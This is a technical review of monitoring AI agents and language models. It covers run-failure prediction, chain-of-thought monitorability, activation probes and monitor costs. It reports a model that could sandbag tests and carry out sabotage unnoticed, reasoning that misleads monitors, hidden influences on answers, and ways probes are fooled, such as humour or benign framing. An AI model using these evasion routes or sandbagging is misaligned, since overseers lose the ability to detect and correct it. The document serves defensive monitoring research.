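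To predict which runs would fail, Cho's team gave a classifier several surprise measures and features of each state, such as the number of visits, message length and error rate. On eight datasets of real runs, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

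On most of these datasets, a run counts as failed if the agent didn't complete its task, whether or not it did harm. The exception is ATBench, a benchmark with safety labels, where the AUROC was 0.89.

### What repetition predicts

Failed coding runs contained more loops, or returns to an earlier state, than successful ones. SWE-agent averaged 54.8 loops in failed runs and 25.3 in successful runs. In SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, the averages were 60.7 and 43.6. The pattern reversed on web and desktop tasks. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, successful runs averaged 9.9 loops and failed runs 6.4, perhaps because finding something on a website often means going back and trying another page. A rule that predicts failure when a run has many loops would therefore do worse than chance on these tasks.

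The number of loops partly reflects the length of a run, since a longer run has room for more loops. On SWE-agent, the number of loops had an AUROC of 0.665 and length alone had 0.659. A larger set of structural features reached 0.790, and adding length did not improve it. Among the other useful features, errors while editing predicted failure and reaching the submit state predicted success. The submit feature can't provide an early warning, because an agent submits at the end of a run.

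For a monitor that works during a run, the researchers tested a rule with a single feature, the cycle rate, which measures how repetitive the run has been so far. They reported these results for SWE-agent at two of the thresholds:

| Cycle rate above | Precision | Recall | Average point of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 59% of the way through the run |
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39% of the way through the run |

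The lower threshold is much less useful than it looks. Since 84.3% of the SWE-agent runs failed, a monitor that flagged every run would have 84.3% precision and 100% recall. The rule flagged about 72% of the successful runs (calculated from the reported figures). If only 10% of runs failed and the error rates stayed the same, the rule's precision would be about 12%.

The higher threshold gives a clearer signal. In the test set of 400 runs, the rule flagged about 38 failed runs and none of the roughly 63 successful ones, which random flagging would almost never do. But with so few successful runs, the true false positive rate could still be almost 5%, despite the 100% precision on this test.

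Recall may be low because a high threshold on repetition mostly catches agents that are stuck and is unlikely to catch one that quickly submits a bad answer. When the researchers sorted the failed runs into two groups, 44% were long runs, many of them stuck in an editing loop, with an average cycle rate of 0.924. The other 56% were short runs with an average cycle rate of 0.755, and nearly all of them ended with a wrong submission.

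### Where the states were too coarse

The runtime monitor, which combined a cycle-rate threshold with a rule about how many different states the agent had visited, did poorly on two datasets. On the SWE-smith runs, it had 100% recall but only 16% precision, no better than flagging everything. On the retail tasks of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, it had 31% precision, slightly worse than flagging runs at random. Cho and colleagues conclude that the states were too coarse for the cycle rate to separate successful runs from failed ones. The number of states can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of monitor was 1.27 times as precise as random flagging on tau2-bench's airline tasks, where the machine had 18 states, compared with 19 for retail.

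Engineers can make the states finer by using more specific labels. When the researchers labeled messages only by who sent them, four datasets ended up with three or fewer activities each. Restoring the finer labels raised the AUROC on those datasets by 0.05 to 0.20. However, finer labels make each state occur less often in the training data, so its probabilities become less reliable.

Even a detailed action label leaves out most of the action's content. An agent that emails a report to its owner and one that emails a password to a stranger may both read a file and then send a message. If the labels are only "read" and "send", the two runs pass through the same states. Features such as message length might separate them, but only by chance. Action sequences are therefore better suited to finding stuck or unusual agents than harmful content.

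These features take little compute. Replaying a run through the machine takes about 0.006 milliseconds. They also carry over to a different language model, with some loss of performance. On tau2-bench, failure predictors had an average AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same language model, and 0.786 when tested on a different one.

### What written reasoning adds

A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) may find a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. This works only if the reasoning is readable and complete, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls legibility and coverage. The paper also points out that a model can plan a safe response and then produce a harmful one, which is a reason to give the monitor the response and actions as well.

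Measurements so far suggest that a model's reasoning adds a lot of information to what its answer shows. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models on questions with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence. The influence appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. For those cases, the paper suggests monitoring the model's internal activations.

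*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that repeat the same internal computation several times for each token. It compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the final actions or all the messages, and the action-only monitor did much worse than the other two. In some examples, the final answer left out an explanation that was explicit in the reasoning, although the researchers had asked the model to include a brief one. They chose these examples as illustrations, and the pattern didn't appear in every run.

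These studies measure whether a monitor can detect what influenced an answer, so they only indirectly test whether it would detect a harmful plan. For robots, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect mistaken reasoning. The monitor flagged 83.6% of the incorrect reasoning and 13.4% of the correct reasoning. The robot's statements about what an object was were right 94.4% of the time, but its statements about whether it was holding the object were right only 69.3% of the time. A monitor that relied on this reasoning as a description of the scene would often be wrong.

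### When reasoning misleads a monitor

Adding the reasoning can also make a monitor less accurate. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave monitors written rules and a model's final answer, with or without the reasoning. In some cases the monitor correctly flagged a violation when it had only the answer, but passed the same answer when it also had the reasoning, which contained arguments for it. The number of such cases rose during training on every task in the study. A small monitor with this weakness is unlikely to refer such cases to a larger one.

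In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), monitors sometimes couldn't tell from a model's reasoning that a particular factor had influenced its answer, even when the model needed written reasoning to reach that answer. The paper measures this with a score that counts only those cases. The result is evidence against one defence of reasoning monitors, which is that a model can't hide its reasoning on tasks it can do only by writing the steps down. A model may need to write down some of its steps but not the factor the monitor is meant to detect.

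Tests can also overstate how well a reasoning monitor will perform if they give it the correct answer, which nobody has in advance in real use. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language-model monitors varying access to a trusted reference answer. With the reference, balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases correctly passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Recall rose by 0.299 on cases with a wrong final answer, but there was no evidence of improvement on cases where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer. Much of the gain apparently came from comparing answers, not from checking the steps. Given a false reference answer, the monitors flagged sound reasoning far more often and usually placed the supposed error at a step in the middle.

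### How reasoning changes from one model to the next

How useful a model's written reasoning is to a monitor depends on how developers train the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that ordinary task training need not preserve details that matter only to a monitor. The paper studies models whose reasoning became harder to monitor after training that compressed it or put it under direct pressure from a monitor. Further training restored much of the lost monitorability. This training used no feedback from a monitor, so the models had no particular monitor to learn to evade. It also improved predictions of safety behaviour for models whose reasoning had not been degraded first.

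OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes there. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. Forkast, a news site, puts the measure of control at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol, and reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that produces less readable reasoning.

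When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and it found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Because Astra's monitorability has also fallen, the drop in flags could reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning or both.

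OpenAI still shows its internal monitors the full record of Astra's work, including the reasoning, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task. A team that relies on reasoning can't assume that a monitor's recall will carry over to the next model. Each time the model changes, the team can check by running the monitor on the same known harmful cases with and without the reasoning. If recall with the reasoning has fallen closer to recall without it, the reasoning has become less useful, even if the monitor's false positive rate hasn't changed.

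## Features taken from a model's internal activations

Some influences on a model's behaviour appear in neither its answer nor its written reasoning. A probe can look for them in the model's activations. The numbers in the activations serve as the features, so nobody has to design or list them in advance. One activation in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, contains 8,192 numbers, and the probe learns a weight for each from labeled texts. Engineers mainly decide which layers the probe reads and how to combine the scores for each token into one score for the whole text.

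### The linear probe

For token j, with activation xⱼ, a linear probe computes a raw score:

zⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

After σ, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, +5 becomes 0.99 and −1 becomes 0.27.

Developers train the probe by running the labeled texts through the monitored model, recording the activations, and adjusting w and b to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. A text to which the probe gives a score of p adds −ln p to the cross-entropy if it is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. A harmful text therefore adds about 0.7 if its score is 0.5 and about 4.6 if its score is 0.01.

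A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so it works well only if harmful and harmless texts differ along a single direction in activation space. Kramár and colleagues relaxed this condition by putting a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, between the activation and the final weights. Other designs add products of the activation's numbers (polynomial features) or first pass the activation through a sparse autoencoder.

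### Which layers to read

The best single layer is often near the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on different layers of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. On held-out parts of the training data, accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. They used layer 31, based on an earlier run. Kramár's team also used a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash.

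Cunningham and colleagues instead joined the activations of all layers into one list. They tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. With the probe reading all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded at a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary chatbot conversations. Every probe that read fewer layers did worse.

Reading all layers instead of one makes the probe much larger. In Llama-3.3-70B, it would have 655,360 weights, compared with 8,192. Kramár's team recommends saving a single layer's activations to disk so that each new probe design can reuse them. Saved activations from all layers take up so much space that Cunningham's team found it faster to rerun the monitored model than to load them.

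Engineers can also choose what to read within a layer. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and an MLP, to a running total called the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Most probes read the residual stream, but He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, consistently got better results from the two components' outputs than from the residual stream. In their tests, attention outputs worked best for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry, so a team with a different task would have to try both.

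### From token scores to one score

A probe produces thousands of scores for a long text, but the operator needs a single decision. The table lists the usual ways to combine the scores for a text of n tokens. In the two rows with y, yⱼ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it, if the probe uses one.

| Method | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σ zⱼ |
| Last token | zₙ |
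| Exponential moving average with maximum | max eⱼ, where eⱼ = α·zⱼ + (1 − α)·eⱼ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 |
| Attention weighting | Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ) |
| Maximum per head | Σ over heads h of maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ) |
| Maximum over rolling windows of m tokens | maxₜ (zₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / m |

In attention weighting, the probe learns two lists of weights: v determines how harmful a token looks, and q determines how much that token counts. Each pair of lists is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results. Kramár and colleagues point out that the probe doesn't have to start again at each new token, because it can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of the weighted average.

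An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A text has 10,000 tokens. Twenty adjacent tokens are harmful and have a raw score of +5 each, and the rest score −1 each. The mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000, or −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a text with no harmful tokens. The table compares this text with a second one, in which a single token scores +5 by mistake.

| Method | 20 harmful tokens in a row | One stray token |
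|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum of single tokens | +5 | +5 |
| Moving average with maximum, α = 0.5 | +5 | +2 |
| Maximum over windows of 10 | +5 | −0.4 |
| Maximum over windows of 40 | +2 | −0.85 |

With a threshold of 0, the rolling windows flag the first text and pass the second. The mean misses the harmful passage, and the other two methods also flag the stray token. The window shouldn't be much longer than the harmful passages, because the ordinary tokens around them lower the average.

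Attention weighting only partly solves the problem of long texts. Suppose a probe weights each token by e raised to the power of its raw score, so a harmful token counts about 400 times as much as an ordinary one. The first text then scores +1.7. If that text grows to a million tokens but still has only the same 20 harmful ones, the ordinary tokens outweigh them and the score falls to −0.95.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because every additional window is another chance of a false flag. If one harmless window in a million scores above the threshold, a text with a million harmless windows has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000). For a text with a thousand windows, the chance is 0.1%. To get the same 0.1% on the longer text, the rate per window would have to fall to about one in a billion. These figures assume that the windows are independent.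 Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so their errors cluster and the true probability is lower.

No single way of combining information across tokens is best for every task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions*, attention, softmax weighting (which weights each token by its own score) and the mean did best, and the last token did consistently badly. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting sentences about environmental matters, and the maximum worked best for social and governance matters. For detecting false statements in long answers, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the maximum better than the mean, and on one model its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The maximum suits properties that a few words can establish, but the mean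 is better for those that depend on the whole conversation.

### Short training texts and million-token prompts

Kramár's team tested both risks on real probes that scored whether requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash sought help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long, including attacks, harmless questions about cybersecurity and ordinary requests.

The long test prompts were short requests surrounded by entire codebases. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last codebase.

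| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average with maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum per head | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
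| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The first four probes had similar results on short prompts but failed in opposite ways on long ones. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, as expected from the dilution in the example. The paper says the attention probe flags too much on long texts, but in these results it flagged no long ordinary prompts. The two probes that take a maximum over the whole text caught nearly every long attack but flagged far more ordinary prompts. A 20-head version of the per-head maximum missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts, too many for it to be useful as a monitor.

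The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments. It has ten heads and computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. Ordinary tokens can't dilute a harmful passage much in such a short window, and a single stray token has less influence than it would if the probe took a plain maximum over individual tokens.

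The test data differed from the training data in more than length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Its weighted test error, which combines all the error rates, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor, and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. Results varied widely between test sets, and no probe or language model was best on all of them.

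The last row of the table shows that an attention probe can learn to handle long prompts if it trains on them. That training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations need so much memory. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B would take up about 16 GB for a million-token prompt. The team's long activations didn't fit in its processors' memory, so it had to build a system that moved them in and out during training. The rolling-window probe got most of the same benefit from changing one formula.

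### An automated search for better probes

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system, to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers report that the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible performance.

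An early design from the search amounted to taking each head's maximum and giving it a learned weight, a method the team had also found by hand. The final design used both the highest and lowest values over all tokens and added gates that can reduce a value's influence. It missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long ordinary prompts. Its overall error didn't differ reliably from the selected probe's.

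The scores that guided this search came partly from long prompts, so it wasn't a clean test of learning from short texts alone. Part of the apparent progress was also luck, because training the same design twice gives slightly different probes, and the search kept those that happened to score well. Kramár's team reduced this effect by training each design several times. Late in the run, the programs contained comments about ideas like "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the instructions was to try something crazy.

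On 12 other classification datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, the designs found by search and the plain attention probe both had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for a simple logistic regression. The more complicated designs are therefore worth using mainly when the deployed monitor will process much longer texts than those it was trained on.

### Training a probe that scores text as it streams

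Kramár and colleagues monitored only prompts, which are complete before the probe scores them. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to stop a harmful reply while the model was still writing it. To do this, the probe must produce a usable score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange.

This causes a problem at the beginning of an exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss counts that paragraph once as harmful and once as harmless, so training pushes its score towards 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch uncertain cases would then flag harmless openings.

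Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, to give a smoothed score z̄ₜ, so that a single odd token couldn't decide the outcome. They then gave each position a weight that grows with its smoothed score:

loss = Σ uₜ · CE(label, σ(z̄ₜ)), where uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ / τ)

CE is the cross-entropy, and τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In a harmful exchange with just two positions, an operator would want scores such as −4 for a harmless opening and +4 for a harmful passage. With equal weights, these scores give an average loss of 2.02, nearly all of it from the opening. With the new weights, the opening gets only 0.03% of the weight and the loss is 0.02, so training leaves the scores almost unchanged.

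If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, the new weights would raise the loss from 2.02 to 4.02, because nearly all the weight would fall on the mistaken +4. This higher penalty suits streaming, where one false flag cuts off the rest of the reply. Weighting by the score's absolute value wouldn't work, because it would penalise confident "harmless" scores given before any harm had appeared.

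In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers reported these results for a probe on Claude Sonnet 4:

- Without smoothing or the new weights, the probe let through the most attacks. Each change helped, and using both worked best.
- Windows of around 16 tokens did best, and both much shorter and much longer ones did worse.
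- Two other loss functions, based on the highest score so far, were less effective. One likely reason is that training on a maximum adjusts the probe using only one position at a time.
- About a quarter of the training data was enough, and more didn't improve the probe.

The finished probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of two fine-tuned language models and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attack figures may somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful text had appeared. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how well the probe works on million-token prompts.

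### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

He et al. argue that the remaining false positives come partly from how probes combine scores. A method that emphasises the highest scores can flag a biologist's harmless question because it contains a few alarming terms. The problem persisted even though Anthropic's training data included many harmless scientific conversations.

One probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of using only the highest. Its training also penalises uneven scores across suspicious parts of harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, since a harmful request and its answer may be far apart. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall was 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming probes.

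But the windows overlap, so one stray token is part of 16 windows, and all of the top eight may depend on it. Averaging them therefore doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. The penalty on uneven scores may account for much of the gain. On the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where the texts averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the method was only slightly better than Anthropic's and sometimes slightly worse than the best of the simpler probes.

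### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie's team asked whether a probe trained only on invented conversations would work on real ones. The probe was meant to flag high-stakes conversations, a broader category than attacks. A conversation counted as high-stakes if it indicated that the model's output could have serious consequences, as in a request for medical or investment advice.

OpenAI's GPT-4o invented situations with high or low stakes, then wrote messages for them in different tones, lengths and languages. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, such as "trivial" for low stakes. The researchers removed messages in which such words revealed the stakes, along with any that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical records, mental health posts and simulated tool use.

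The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across these sets, which was better than language models with 1 billion parameters and about as good as those with 8 to 12 billion. Larger prompted models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better than the probes. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be the sole basis for action where a false alarm directly affects a user.

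Real traffic would probably be harder to classify than the test sets, because the researchers again discarded the cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled the test sets too, and a probe could have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes rather than what a person would, although the researchers' own labels agreed well with GPT-4o's on a sample.

About 100 handwritten prompts designed to mislead the probe revealed specific weaknesses. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Some dangerous requests scored lower when they contained humour or came after a harmless request for a travel plan. In another example, "jammer" had a high harm score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the total score was low.

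### Whether a probe detects harm or something that accompanies it

A probe learns any difference that separates its training examples, whether or not the engineers intended it. Suppose every harmful example is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking. Let c be 1 for chemistry and 0 otherwise, and h be 1 for harmful intent and 0 otherwise. A probe with the score 4c + 2h − 3 classifies every training example correctly, giving the harmful ones +3 and the harmless ones −3. But it gives a chemistry student's homework +1 and flags it, and it gives a harmful request on another topic −1 and misses it. The training data can't correct these weights because c and h are equal in every example.

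In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed how large this effect can be. They trained probes to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless instructions, then tested them on other collections of harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Harmful requests in training | Accuracy on the same collections | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
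|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

None of the probes on seven models caught more than 43.4% of the requests in either unseen collection. The near-zero results may have occurred because the probes learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless training texts and most of the unseen attacks are instructions, so such a probe would do very well in training and miss almost every attack.

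Two further experiments support this kind of explanation. In the first, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When a language model reworded the harmless versions from the two collections in the table, the probes left 83% to 100% of them unflagged. In the second, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

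Wang and colleagues also found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections. The collections were therefore easy to separate by wording, though the probes may not have used the same cues. Most of the experiments used only the last layer's activations at the last token and a narrow set of training texts, so the results are stronger evidence against training probes this way than against probes in general.

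Probes with more varied training appear to detect more than topic. The probe that Kramár's team selected caught 91% of short attacks but flagged only 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity. If it had detected only the topic, the two rates would have been about the same. Topic still had some effect, since the probe flagged just 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. When He and colleagues applied probes trained on ordinary text to models that had learned to communicate in ciphers, the AUROC reached 98.85%. These ciphers change the spelling of every word, so a probe that depended on familiar spellings would probably have failed.

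Even a probe that detects the right property can fail on new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did poorly on others, especially when the answers were long, but separate probes for each task did well. The activations still contained the information on the new tasks but encoded it differently, so the old weights no longer fit.

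When the activations still contain the relevant information, training on new examples can restore much of a probe's lost accuracy. McKenzie's team clearly improved its probes by adding as few as 32 labeled conversations from the setting where the probes would be used. With more examples, the probes outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The invented conversations remained useful when 256 real ones were available. The language models received no such extra training, so this comparison favours the probes. The new examples also need to include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Another hundred harmful chemistry requests would change the chemistry probe little, while a few chemistry homework questions would train it not to treat chemistry alone as a sign of harm.

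## What features cost and how to choose them under a budget

The best probes McKenzie and colleagues tested ranked conversations about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using far less computation. Two formulas show how much less.

### Operations per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a probe on L layers with activations of length d needs about 2Ld operations per token. An external classifier that is a language model with N parameters also does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so it needs about 2N operations per token.

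Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192 and performs about 140 billion operations per token. The table compares the computation of several monitors with that figure.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the monitored model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 16,384 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.0009% |
| External classifier, 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 11% |
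| External classifier, 70 billion parameters | 140 billion | 100% |

The probe on all layers needs about 12,000 times less computation than the smaller classifier.

The actual amount of computation differs from what these formulas predict. N should count only the parameters that a model uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters may use fewer than 4 billion at a time, because it sends each token through a small part of the network. Attention adds work that grows with the length of the text, and a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has to process those tokens too. Software also affects the total. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their large classifier with an updated one that needed a third as much computation, partly because its pipeline was more efficient. They estimated that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers added 23%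 to the service's computation.

### Delay beside the agent's own turn

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured computation and delay for monitors of software agents. Their test environment, CAPE-Bench, gives an agent simulated tools and a task that has two versions. The versions differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether a critical action is authorised. The monitor must score the action after the agent has reasoned about it and before the tool runs.

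The low-compute monitor is a linear probe that runs on five layers once per action. The researchers train two copies on different parts of the data and average them. For gpt-oss, whose activations contain 2,880 numbers, the formula gives 2 × 5 × 2,880 = 28,800 operations per copy, or 57,600 in all. The exact count was 57,642.

The expensive monitor is a 27-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3.8, which reads the agent's history and reasoning and then reasons in writing itself. It processes about 4,000 tokens per action and needs around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. These are the measured delays:

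| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Readout, once the activations are available | 9 to 19 microseconds |
| Scoring an action with an extra forward pass | 32 to 97 milliseconds |
| The agent's own turn | 5.8 s (gpt-oss), 8.8 s (Gemma-4), 30 s (Qwen3.8) |
| Reasoning monitor | about 33 s |

If the serving software doesn't provide the agent's activations, the system has to run the text through the model again, and that pass accounts for nearly all of the delay in the second row. The reasoning monitor took longer than any of the three agents' turns, and a tenth of its calls took longer than 55 seconds.

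Reusing the monitor's earlier computation on the same episode cut its operations by roughly half. Most of the remaining operations came from its written reasoning, which averaged 1,823 tokens per call. Shortening this reasoning would therefore save more computation than better caching, but it might also make the monitor less accurate.

The readout was less accurate than the reasoning monitor, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Its AUROC was 0.941, against 0.944 for the reasoning monitor, and it trailed by 0.022 on the cases that both scored. The researchers claim an advantage in cost and timing at this stage, which their figures support. The readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, but also 7% to 14% of authorised critical actions.

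Each check needs to take little compute because the monitor has to check every action. When the readout flagged an action, the system added a vector to the agent's activations to make violations less likely, then generated the turn again. If the system did this only once, 70% of the violations it had prevented on Gemma-4 came back within the next six turns. Checking every action cut the share of Gemma-4's test runs with a violation from 68% to 15%. However, repeated false alarms reduced the share of authorised tasks that Gemma-4 completed from 100% to 94%. That share returned to 100% when the system asked an approver about any further flags instead of changing the agent's turn again.

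### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

When each action must wait for the monitor, the monitor's delay adds to the agent's. If Gemma-4 takes 20 actions, its own turns last about 3 minutes. A reasoning monitor adds 11 minutes, and a readout with an extra forward pass adds at most 2 seconds.

A monitor that runs after the agent has acted adds no delay and can process cases in batches, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Batching 24 calls cut the processor time of the reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* from 33 seconds per call to 3.2. But the whole batch takes about 76 seconds on one processor, which is too long to make an agent wait at every step.

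Reviewing actions after they happen works if people can still reverse them, as with an edit to a draft, but it is too late for a payment or a leaked password. If a team can reliably list the actions that nobody can undo, it can make only those wait for review and check the rest afterward in batches.

### Memory, access and retraining

Each activation takes up memory for as long as the monitor needs it. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with a width of 3,584, so at two bytes per number the activations for one token take up about 300 kilobytes. Those for a text of 10,000 tokens take up about 3 gigabytes. If a probe needs only an average over the text, the software can keep one running total per layer instead. At four bytes per number, these totals take up about 602 kilobytes, however long the text is.

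Even a small amount of memory per request adds up when a server handles many requests. Language models store results for earlier tokens in the key-value cache, and monitors draw on the same memory. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, ran 1,000 probes at once beside Gemma-2-9B. When the probes used all layers and all tokens, conventional designs with small neural networks or sparse autoencoders stored 439 to 588 KiB per request. This reduced the cache to between 68% and 72% of its normal capacity and the server's throughput to between 66% and 81% of normal. A single probe of either type on one layer would barely have affected the measurements.

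A probe can't be used without access to a model's activations, however little compute it needs. Fayyazi and colleagues could therefore test their readout only on models with open weights. For closed models, they tried having an open model read the closed agent's transcript, then applying the readout to the open model's activations. This separated forbidden from permitted actions with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the result wasn't statistically reliable. It also requires a full forward pass through a second model, which removes most of the compute savings.

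A probe's weights fit only the model they were trained on, because another model encodes the same information differently. Fitting new weights takes minutes, but someone has to collect labeled activations from the new model. A new task can require the same work. The readout from CAPE-Bench fired on 7% of gpt-oss's tool calls that followed instructions planted by an attacker. The readout tracks whether the agent believes an action is authorised, and the agent took these instructions for the user's own. After the researchers refitted the readout on 29 tasks from AgentDojo, a test set for such attacks, it fired on 89%. When the refitted readout checked every action, the share of attacks that succeeded on 68 new tasks fell from 28.5% to 17.5%.

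An external classifier reads text, so it can keep working when the developer changes the monitored model. The team still has to retest the classifier, since the new model may write differently.

### When a dearer classifier is no better

A more expensive external classifier doesn't necessarily judge better. *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as monitors of multi-agent systems by comparing their judgements with human labels. Each model read 100 logs and judged whether each of nine kinds of failure, such as needless repetition or lost context, was present, which gave 900 judgements per model.

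| Model | Wrong judgements | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 96.22% | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 94.89% | $0.31 |
| Gemini-3-pro-preview | 31 | 96.56% | $3.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32 | 96.44% | $4.89 |

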